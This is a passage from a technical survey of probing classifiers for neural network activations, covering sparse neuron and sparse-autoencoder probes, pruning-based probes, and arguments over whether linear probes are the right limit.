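| Transcribing read English | Recurrent network | Conformer (attention and convolution) | 0.97 |
| Verifying a speaker's identity | Time-delay network | Larger time-delay network with attention | 0.75 |
| Classifying a spoken request | Linear, on the average over time | Recurrent network | 0.66 |
| Transcribing Welsh | Recurrent network | Two dense layers, one moment at a time | 0.62 |
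| Transcribing spontaneous English | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | 0.56 |
| Recognizing emotion | Linear, on the average over time | Time-delay network with attention | 0.34 |
| Transcribing Basque | Recurrent network | Two dense layers, one moment at a time | 0.15 |

Read English speech is the exception, perhaps because developers have long used the same recordings to train and test speech encoders. For emotion, the large versions of four encoders all beat their smaller versions with the linear probe, but three of the four lost with the more flexible probe. The large wav2vec 2.0 fell from third place to last.

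Factors other than capacity also contribute to these changes. The second emotion probe can use the order of sounds, which a linear probe on the average over time cannot. For Basque and Welsh, the second probe was smaller than the first, with about 2 million parameters instead of 40 million. With only nine encoders, a few changes in their ranking can also change the correlation a lot.

Zaiem and colleagues recommend larger probes because they are usually more accurate and let small encoders compete with large ones. That is sensible advice for building a speech system, but the results are weaker evidence of what the encoders represent, because larger probes learn more of the task themselves. On plain spectrograms, with no encoder, the linear emotion probe scored 48.5 percent and the second probe scored 65.7. The average advantage of using an encoder shrank from about 19 points with the linear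 probe to 7 with the second.

The choice of probe also changed which layers seemed to matter. Each probe received a weighted mixture of all the encoder's layers and learned the weights during training. For emotion, the linear probe used only layers above the ninth, while the larger probe also used lower ones.

To test whether this mattered, Zaiem and colleagues swapped the layer weights between the probes on four encoders. The larger probe averaged 73.4 percent with its own mixture and 68.6 percent with the linear probe's. The linear probe averaged 67.5 percent with either. The linear probe's heavier weighting of upper layers was poor evidence that they encoded emotion better, since it did equally well with a mixture that included lower layers.

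## Probes limited to a few neurons or features

A limit on the number of neurons a probe can read may also change which layer appears to encode a concept best. Imagine two layers and a yes/no concept that applies to half of the examples. An informative neuron has an average activation of +μ when the concept applies and −μ when it does not, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The best probe on *k* equally informative neurons adds them up. The sum averages +*k*μ or −*k*μ, but the standard deviation of its noise grows only to √*k* × σ, because independent errors partly cancel. The probe's accuracy is therefore

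Φ(√*k* × μ/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose that layer A has one informative neuron, with μ/σ = 1.5, and that layer B has 16 weaker ones, with μ/σ = 0.5 each. Their accuracies, in percent, are:

| Neurons allowed (*k*) | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 69.1 |
| 4 | 93.3 | 84.1 |
| 9 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 16 | 93.3 | 97.7 |

A probe limited to one neuron will perform far better on layer A, while a probe allowed 16 neurons will perform better on layer B. Both measurements are correct, because the concept can be read from a single neuron in layer A, but layer B contains more total information about it.

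The crossing at *k* = 9 depends on the noise being independent. If the noise in every pair of layer B's neurons had a correlation of just 0.1, all 16 neurons together would reach only 89.7 percent, and layer A would stay ahead at every *k*.

### Choosing the neurons

In a real layer, the researcher has to find the informative neurons. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has 16,384 neurons per layer, which gives about 134 million possible pairs and 733 billion possible triples. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared several shortcuts for yes/no concepts. Most of them follow the same steps:

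1. Score every neuron on the training data.
2. Keep the *k* neurons with the highest scores.
3. Train a new logistic regression probe on those neurons alone.
4. Test it on held-out examples, and repeat for other values of *k*.

The simplest score is the difference between a neuron's average activation when the concept applies and when it does not. The F-statistic also accounts for how much the activation varies within each class. Mutual information measures how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can be high for a neuron whose activation is moderate when the concept applies and either very high or very low otherwise, although a linear probe on that neuron could make little use of the pattern. Another option is to train a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty and rank the neurons by the size of their weights.

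Scoring neurons one at a time ignores overlap between them. Suppose two neurons are exact copies with μ/σ = 1, and a third, independent neuron has μ/σ = 0.9. The top two by score are the copies, which together give 84.1 percent accuracy, the same as either alone. One copy plus the third neuron would give 91.1 percent.

Iterative pruning partly accounts for overlap. It trains a probe on many neurons, discards those with the smallest weights and retrains on the rest, repeating until *k* neurons remain. Exact optimization goes further by searching directly for the best subset of *k* neurons, with a proof that no other such subset achieves a lower training loss.

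The table gives average results for Gurnee and colleagues' probes, using the best layer for each model and concept. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1.

| Selection method | F1, *k* = 1 | F1, *k* = 4 | F1, *k* = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
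| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact optimization | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The difference of class means works almost as well as the slower methods. L1 weights do worst among the serious methods at *k* = 1 and best at *k* = 8, probably because the weights of a jointly trained probe reflect what each neuron adds beyond the others.

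To save time, Gurnee and colleagues applied exact optimization only to the 50 neurons with the largest differences of class means. It often hit their one-minute time limit, and even when it finished, the subset it found was guaranteed to be the best only among those 50 neurons, not in the whole layer.

### Why the nonlinearity matters

Counting neurons makes sense only if individual neurons are meaningful units. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, every layer reads from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Each layer's MLP block multiplies this vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Gurnee and colleagues use "neuron" only for the nonlinear function's outputs.

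An activation function such as ReLU acts on each number separately, so the choice of coordinates affects the result. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Training can therefore favor aligning useful features with particular neurons. If the residual stream were rotated, however, the surrounding matrices could be adjusted to keep the model's output the same, so there is little reason to expect a concept to lie on one coordinate there.

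Gurnee and colleagues trained one-neuron probes on early layers of a Pythia model with a billion parameters to detect two-word phrases such as "social security". They then repeated the test after mixing the neurons with random matrices. The best 50 original neurons detected the phrases better than the best 50 coordinates of the mixed activations.

### Sparse probes on the Pythia models

The main study covered more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included the language of a text, parts of speech, two-word phrases and facts about people, such as their occupation. Gurnee and colleagues used iterative pruning to reduce the probes from 256 neurons to one.

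On average, larger models represented concepts in fewer neurons. This was clearest for programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little with scale. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models used fewer neurons than larger ones.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may split a broad concept among several specialized neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, whereas a large one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting. If so, a one-neuron probe for capitals would score lower on the larger model even though it makes finer distinctions. Comparing models at *k* = 1 would then mislead in the same way as comparing layers A and B.

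A probe limited to very few neurons can also miss a concept. Sparse probes did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, and accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90 percent on the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the larger probe detected a pattern associated with unexpected completions rather than falsehood itself, so they do not treat its accuracy as evidence that the model represents truth.

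Deleting single neurons gave mixed results. Setting a neuron for French to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French text by 8 percent, with almost no effect on other languages. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the increase was 0.2 percent. Deleting neurons that predicted whether a person was alive, or their gender or occupation, had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The model may have computed the facts elsewhere, or other neurons may have carried the same information.

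Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes lack the capacity to memorize. The VC bounds given earlier support this for very small *k*. On a layer of 16,384 neurons, a one-neuron probe cannot fit every labeling of a set of more than about 31 examples. With 256 neurons, the limit is about 3,800, so the argument is much weaker at the upper end of their range.

Even a one-neuron probe can mislead if its dataset is too narrow. Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons in early layers that almost perfectly separated a phrase such as "social security" from phrases that shared one of its words, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen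 negative examples to lower the score much.

The neurons that represent phrases are evidence of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each neuron helps represent many phrases, but the combination of active neurons can still identify a single phrase. The sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

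Low accuracy at *k* = 1 and high accuracy at *k* = 3 do not establish superposition. Suppose a layer has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players. A probe for living female soccer players would need all three, even if each neuron had a single clear meaning. A concept can also be a union, such as "athlete" in a layer with a separate neuron for each sport. Researchers can recognize a union because usually only one of the neurons is active for each athlete, but this check does not work for concepts that require several properties at once.

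### Searching many subsets with one probe

A researcher can select neurons greedily, adding whichever neuron most improves the current probe, instead of scoring neurons separately. Choosing 50 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's output this way requires training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes.

In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) trained a single probe that can be restricted to any subset of dimensions without retraining. The probe fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the activations of each class, using a mean for every dimension and a table of variances and covariances. To get the probe for dimensions 3 and 7, one keeps only their means, variances and covariance for each class.

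This probe limits the number of dimensions it reads more than the way it uses them. With 50 dimensions, it has 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances for each class, whereas a yes/no linear probe has 50 weights and a constant. Its boundary between two classes can also be curved.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to grammatical attributes, such as tense and number, in 36 languages. They compared the final layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, whose vectors ignore context. About 10 dimensions were enough to encode an attribute in fastText, while BERT needed about 35. Two fastText dimensions provided 30.6 percent of the information needed to determine the attribute, about twice as much as two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, fastText's lead shrank to 5.3 percentage points.

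BERT thus resembles layer B, with information spread over more dimensions, but on average it did not overtake fastText within the range tested. However, BERT was ahead on gender, number and animacy at 50 dimensions, and in the Indic languages it was more concentrated than fastText even at two dimensions.

The dimensions of BERT's final output do not come directly from an elementwise nonlinearity. Rotating the coordinates could change the counts of 10 and 35, so these counts depend on the choice of coordinates as well as on what the vectors contain.

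The Gaussian assumption is a further weakness, because some informative dimensions have very different distributions. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) replaced the Gaussian probe with a linear one. Each training step uses a different random subset of dimensions and sets the others to zero. This is much like dropout on the inputs, except that the method also learns how often to include each dimension. The trained probe can predict from any subset. Across 29 combinations of language and attribute, it generally extracted more information from multilingual BERT than the Gaussian probe or a linear probe trained on all dimensions at once.

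### A good ranking or a good classifier

Sparse probing produces a list of neurons and an accuracy score, and researchers often treat high accuracy as evidence that the list is good. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that a strong classifier can reach high accuracy even when the list is bad.

They ranked the neurons of multilingual BERT in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by greedy selection with the Gaussian probe, and by the difference of class means. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly least informative neurons came first, and added a random ranking. They trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on the top neurons from each of the seven rankings, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

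In almost half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier was the better one, especially on parts of speech. In other cases it failed to model the activations and occasionally scored lower than always guessing the most common label would.

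Memorization explains part of the Gaussian classifier's success. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear classifier had higher selectivity in all 156 combinations. Many words in the part-of-speech data belong to small closed groups, such as pronouns and determiners, so a classifier that recognizes the word can usually give the right tag.

Using the same classifier for every list makes the comparison of rankings fairer. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian probe's list when it could use only a few neurons, and better with its own list when it could use many. The best ranking therefore depends on *k*, as does the best layer.

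Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether BERT uses the neurons on each list. They shifted the top neurons from the average for one value of an attribute toward the average for another, then checked whether BERT predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, this happened in up to 37 percent of cases with the list based on class means, 29 percent with the linear probe's list and 25 percent with the Gaussian probe's. Setting 50 neurons to zero almost never had this effect.

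They conclude that the list based on class means favours neurons that the model uses, but their test gives that list an advantage. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the class means, and the list consists of the neurons for which this difference is largest. Neither of the other two lists has this advantage. Of those two, the linear probe's list did better in most cases, even though the Gaussian classifier was usually more accurate in the probing tests.

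### Pruning the model instead of adding a probe

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) applies sparsity to BERT's own weights. The method deletes some of these weights, without changing the rest, so that the remaining network performs the probing task.

Every weight, or group of weights, has a mask that either keeps it or sets it to zero. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes/no choice, so during training each mask takes a random value between 0 and 1, with a substantial chance of being exactly 0 or 1. Training adjusts the distribution of these values, and a penalty on the expected share of nonzero masks encourages it to set more weights to zero.

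Cao and colleagues compared this with an MLP probe on BERT's output. They tested both methods on the trained model, on a copy with random weights in all layers above the word embeddings, and on a copy whose embeddings were also random. The scores, all in percent, are accuracy for tagging, labelled attachment score for parsing, and F1 for named entity recognition.

| Task and method | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
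|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Tagging, MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing, subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing, MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Named entities, subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Named entities, MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

They conclude that pruning is better than the MLP at finding properties in a trained model and worse at learning the tasks by itself. The results support the first claim on all three tasks, but they clearly support the second only on named entities with the whole model randomized. On tagging, pruning scored higher than the MLP on both random copies, and on parsing with random layers the two were almost equal.

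Randomizing the model's weights also damages the pruning method, as it did the method in Li and colleagues' test of prompting. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning alone adapted a trained image classifier to new tasks. Finding a subnetwork that tags words therefore does not prove that BERT already tagged them. A control task with random labels on the trained model would better test how much the pruning can learn.

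They also measured how many bits each probe takes to describe. In its simplest form, the subnetwork has one mask for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, so describing it takes 72 bits. It still tagged and parsed well at that size, while the MLP's accuracy fell sharply at around 20,000 bits.

The 72 bits do not include the final classification layer that both methods train. For tagging, this layer alone is a linear probe with 768 weights per tag. The smallest subnetwork is therefore an ordinary linear probe on BERT's output, with the option of switching off parts of BERT. The smallest MLPs are much more limited, because they pass only a few directions of the output to the final layer.

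### Features from sparse autoencoders

Individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little, so researchers often convert the activations into features before selecting the probe's inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. A *k*-sparse probe then uses *k* of these features instead of *k* neurons.

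In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 200 SAEs of seven types. For each of 35 yes/no tasks, such as identifying a programming language or someone's profession, they picked the one, two or five features whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression probe on them. On a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, probes on every SAE's features did much better than probes on the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which scored 0.65.

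The type of SAE mattered less. Scores fell within a narrow range, and the ranking depended on how many features each SAE activated at once. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together, did best at the usual settings of roughly 40 to 200 active features. But the best single-feature probes overall came from the original ReLU type, with a large dictionary and more than 200 active features. Karvonen and colleagues focus their analysis on *k* = 1, so their ranking mainly concerns the best single feature in each SAE.

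Outperforming raw coordinates is a weak test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes that read the whole activation vector. They collected 113 yes/no datasets for tasks ranging from detecting spam to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

Their SAE probes were trained with an L1 penalty on the 16 or 128 features whose means differed most between classes. The main baseline was logistic regression with weight decay on all the activations. They also tried MLPs, nearest neighbours, decision trees and regression on principal components. To imitate a researcher choosing a tool, they picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on test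 data.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score, because some did better on the validation data than on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which a restricted probe might have an advantage:

- **Scarce data:** they reduced the training set to as few as two examples.
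- **Imbalanced classes:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent.
- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels were also wrong in this test, so they compared logistic regression directly with a 128-feature SAE probe.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They helped on some datasets, but these could not be identified from the validation data reliably enough to raise the average.

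In these tests, logistic regression predicted held-out data better than the sparse probes did, despite having far more capacity. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so by Cover's result a linear probe on them can fit almost any labeling of 1,024 examples. A probe on 16 features chosen from a dictionary of a million cannot do this, because its VC dimension is at most about 560.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of sparsity, because the SAE also discards some information in the activations. Still, probes improved when they could read more features and when the SAE activated more features at once, which suggests that both limits removed useful information. Newer SAE types did slightly better with 16 features, but the differences were not statistically significant.

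On one dataset, though, a very tight limit may have made the probe less likely to reproduce labelling errors. The task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the dataset's labels. On those disputed examples, a single SAE feature agreed with the language models most often, followed by a 128-feature probe and then logistic regression. Overall accuracy against the language models' labels was about the same for all three probes, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed examples, where the dataset's labels were probably right.

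A single feature can also pick up a shortcut. One feature separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 while responding mainly to full stops, because the AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end with one. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed this by inspecting the feature, although they later reached the same conclusion by checking which words an ordinary logistic regression probe responded to most.

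SAE probes that took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 percent of 60 datasets, compared with 2.2 percent when both used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE probes beat them on 8.7 percent.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight of the tasks on altered data. They translated some texts into other languages, changed the spelling of names, or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression.

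One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French. The feature activated less on each of 15 translations of the phrase than on the English, and not at all on the French.

To check whether irrelevant features caused the loss on altered data, they asked another language model to rank eight features by relevance from written descriptions, then removed the least relevant. Going from eight features to one raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. On a third task, identifying politicians, the probe apparently needed all eight. These gains were small compared with the loss caused by the altered data, so most of that loss came from relevant features that did not carry over.

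## Arguments over whether linearity is the right limit

Most of the probes in the previous section were linear probes with fewer inputs. Researchers have disagreed since 2016 about whether linearity is a sensible limit. Cover's result implies that linearity does little to keep a probe's capacity low in a wide layer. The main arguments for linearity are about what a network, or one part of it, can do with its activations.

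### The final layer is linear

The case for linear probes began with image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the final layer of such a network computes one weighted sum per class. Training therefore pushes the activations just before it to be linearly separable, which means that some set of weights gives the correct class the highest score. A linear probe on an earlier layer shows how close that layer's activations already are to being linearly separable.

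ResNet-50 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes using 16 blocks of layers. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 94 percent after the first block to 31 percent after the last. No layer can add information about the class that the image lacked, so the improvement must come from a change in the information's form. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same picture printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly.

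They also give a practical reason for using linear probes. Training a linear softmax probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With an MLP probe, a low score might just reflect an unlucky training run.

Alain and Bengio's argument for linear probes is strongest at the final layer. They describe linear separability in the middle layers as a by-product of training. Their argument also concerns the classes the network was trained to output. A language model's final layer scores candidates for the next token, which does not require the current word's part of speech to be linearly separable in any layer.

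Even a network's own answers need not be linearly separable if its final layer is nonlinear. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear final layer. The network solved about 95 percent of held-out problems, but a linear probe on the activations entering the MLP got about 20 percent right. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier researchers had found in similar networks, and the linear probe succeeded. In the other runs, a researcher using only linear probes would have missed an answer that the network was about to give.

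### What a failed linear probe shows

Saphra and Lopez (2018) argue in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* that a linear probe's failure does not show that a layer lacks a property, because most layers of a network feed a nonlinear computation. For instance, a word's embedding might store its grammatical tag in a form that can be decoded only in combination with the context. A recurrent layer, which has the context, could recover the tag even though a probe on the embedding alone could not.

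Their alternative is to train a separate tagging network and compare its layers with those of the language model, looking for weighted sums of activations in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other. Ordinary probes with one hidden layer gave nearly constant results throughout the language model's training, even though the model changed substantially. The comparison with taggers showed more change, with part of speech appearing earlier than the topic of the text. However, it still relies on weighted sums, so it could also miss a property that the language model stores in a very different form from the tagger.

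Sometimes a linear probe fails because of how the researcher defined the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes on a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. The probes scored 62 to 75 percent at telling black discs from white ones, but 99 percent at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. A researcher who had tested only for black and white could easily have mistaken the lower scores for evidence of a nonlinear representation.

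A linear probe can succeed even if the labels do not each have an independent direction. Lee and colleagues list language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle. A linear probe could still identify the day, because each of the seven points lies further out in its own direction than the other six do.

### A stand-in for the next stage

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they decode brain activity, and many allow only linear decoders. They reason that a weighted sum is a fair approximation of what a downstream brain region could extract. The restriction also guards against what some call "decoding from the retina". A flexible enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's activity, but that would not show that the retina recognizes objects.

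Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) consider the linear approximation reasonable in many cases but not always accurate in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. Many dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, perform nonlinear computations, and so do most transformations between the layers of a language model. A linear probe can therefore underestimate the information that the next stage can use.

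They recommend choosing the limit according to the research goal:

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable limit on the probe |
|---|---|
| Whether the activations predict a property at all | None |
| Whether the next stage can use the property | The functions that the next stage can compute |
| How the activations are arranged | The hypothesized form, such as a linear one |
| Which activations to change in an intervention | None that follows from the goal |

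Using only linear probes needs no further justification when the hypothesis is that a weighted sum can recover the property. If the goal is to find out what the next stage of processing can use, the restriction should be justified by evidence about that stage. Some researchers also expect simpler probes to be better at finding activations where an intervention would change behaviour, but Ivanova and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had shown this systematically.

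### Linear probes need little tuning

Hewitt and Liang give the more practical argument that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective they tested and reached high selectivity without a search over settings. This makes them a convenient default, but Hewitt and Liang also call full-rank linear probes needlessly large, because cutting the rank to ten barely reduced accuracy. In Zhu and Rudzicz's larger sweep, small MLPs were more selective.

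*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to selectivity as a goal because it favours probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is a normal part of knowing a language. The paper also reinterprets Hewitt and Liang's comparison, in which MLPs often wrongly tagged "Systems" in a company's name as a plural. Because MLPs made fewer mistakes overall, the paper presents the comparison as a reason to use better probes.

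That last argument rests on an accuracy difference of only 0.1 points. There is also a good reply to the first objection. Memorized words may well be part of what a language model knows, but the control task measures how well the probe memorizes labels the model never had.

### Estimating all the information

The same paper proposes dropping the limit. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains about the labels once the activations are known. Subtracting the loss from the initial uncertainty therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations contain about the labels, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a researcher should always use the best-performing probe, however large it is.

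The strongest reply comes from the paper's own theorem that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore show how much the sentence reveals about its grammar, but it would not show anything about BERT.

The paper's experiments illustrate that real probes are imperfect. For each set of vectors, the probe was whichever of 50 trained MLPs best predicted parts of speech on validation data. In English, 0.23 bits of uncertainty per word remained with multilingual BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

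The Turkish result cannot reflect the true amounts of information. BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT's vector must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of 11 languages, though only barely in Telugu. The estimates therefore partly reflected how easily the probes could learn the task from limited data, even though the probes were large and chosen purely for performance. The paper ends by urging researchers to define ease of extraction more precisely, which raises the question of how to limit the probe again.

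### Matching the probe to the component that reads the activations

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, take the limit from the network. They argue that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations, so that it measures how much that component could extract. If *V* is the set of functions that the component can compute, this amount is the *V*-information,

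I_V(*R* → *A*) = H_V(*A*) − H_V(*A* | *R*).

H_V(*A* | *R*) is the lowest expected loss that any function in the allowed set *V* can achieve when predicting the property *A* from the activations *R*, and H_V(*A*) is the lowest without them. The difference, H_V(*A*) − H_V(*A* | *R*), measures how much information about *A* the functions in *V* can extract from the activations. If *V* contains the best possible predictor, this difference equals the ordinary mutual information. With a smaller *V*, it can rise from one layer to the next, as it did in ResNet-50, because a layer can convert information into a form that functions in *V* can use.

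When the reader is a final layer that computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), *V* is the family of linear probes. Other layers call for other probes. An attention head, which determines how much one word's representation draws on each of the others, compares words *i* and *j* with the score

(*Kr*ᵢ)ᵀ(*Qr*ⱼ),

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the two words' activations and *K* and *Q* are matrices. This is a bilinear function, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Pimentel and colleagues trained a probe of exactly this form to predict dependency trees. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees.

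They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The attention-shaped probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa. It extracted far less from an untrained copy of BERT. When they forced *K* and *Q* to be equal, which makes the probe resemble Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, the best English result fell to 23 bits, so the tighter limit had understated what an attention head could use.

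In discussing their dependency results, Hewitt and Liang worried that a bilinear probe misses some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. Under this principle, missing that information is not a defect if a single attention head reads the representation, because the head cannot compute anything beyond a bilinear score either.

The principle works less well for a transformer's MLP blocks. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a probe with the same form as a block would have 16,384 hidden units. Hewitt and Liang's MLP learned 92.8 percent of the random tags with only 1,000 hidden units. A high score from the larger probe would show that such a block could be trained to produce the labels, but the block might do so by memorizing words.

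A component also might not use information that it could extract. The probe has the form of an attention head but learns its own weights. When Pimentel and colleagues used the attention weights BERT itself computes, no single head came close to reproducing the trees. They leave open whether BERT uses the information, perhaps by spreading it over several heads.

### Linear connections inside a transformer

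A transformer also has linear connections below its final layer. The choice of which words a head attends to is nonlinear, but the content it copies from them is only multiplied by matrices. Saurez and colleagues argue that these connections explain why linear probes work so well on transformers.

Their main theorem concerns features that a linear connection can decode in every context. For example, if a weighted sum *w*·*h* has the same value in all contexts that mention France, the activations in those contexts can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*. The information about France that this connection uses therefore always lies in the same subspace.

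The proof is short because its main assumption is close to its conclusion. The theorem covers only "communicable" features, which a linear function must already be able to recover. The theorem shows what follows if a network represents a feature linearly, but it doesn't show that the network has to do so. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that act through nonlinear steps, such as choosing where to attend.

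Their experiments provide better evidence that some features have fixed directions. They compared the activations for a phrase like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" with those for country names such as "France", and picked the closest match. Without training, this method identified 83 percent of examples from five countries in Llama-3-8B, 84 percent from six classes of animals and 52 percent from six emotions. Each figure is for the best attention head for that category, so a typical head would score lower.

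### Requiring the same answer in any coordinates

Instead of looking for the component that reads the activations, Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two language models that give every input the same output scores. Each score is a weighted sum of *d* final-layer activations plus a constant. Suppose that the activations vary in all *d* dimensions and that both weight matrices have rank *d*. The two sets of activations must then be related by an affine transformation,

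*h*′ = *Ah* + *b*,

where *A* is an invertible matrix and *b* a fixed vector.

Without the constants, the proof starts with *d* outputs whose weight vectors are linearly independent. Their scores give *d* equations for the *d* activations, so the scores determine the activations in both models. Because the models have the same scores, a linear map converts one model's activations into the other's. If the scores agree only approximately, a linear map still approximately converts the activations, as long as every direction affects the scores appreciably.

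Lee and Kondor conclude that a claim about what a model represents should not depend on which version of the activations the researcher probed. For every probe in a family, the family should include another that makes the same predictions from the transformed activations. They also require the possible scores to form a finite-dimensional linear space, so every score is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions.

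The only continuous families that meet both conditions are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes have degree one, and degree two adds squares of activations and products of pairs of activations. ReLU functions don't meet the conditions because shifting the activations moves the point where the function bends, and no finite set of ReLUs can reproduce a bend in every possible position.

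The theorem therefore allows linear probes but doesn't favor them, since quadratic probes meet the same condition. The main drawback of quadratic probes is their size. At width 4,096, a full quadratic yes/no probe has 8,394,753 coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear one. Lee and Kondor reduce this number by limiting the rank of the quadratic part, for instance to a single product of two weighted sums.

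The theorem's case against MLP probes is also weaker than it might seem. An MLP with ten hidden units can absorb any affine transformation into its first layer, so the family of ten-unit MLPs passes the invariance test. The theorem excludes this family only because its scores do not fit into a finite-dimensional linear space. Requiring such a space is one way to define a simple probe, but a ten-unit MLP has far fewer weights than a full quadratic probe at the same input width.

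The exact symmetry applies only to the final layer, and Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that the guarantees in earlier theories of why language models develop linear representations also cover only the final layer.

Some evidence suggests that linear maps between models are useful even when the models' outputs differ. Lee and Kondor trained safety probes on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B by fitting a linear map on unlabelled text. Some concepts transferred much better than others, with AUROC on Mistral ranging from 0.67 for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, to 0.97 for sentiment.

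### When random features are enough

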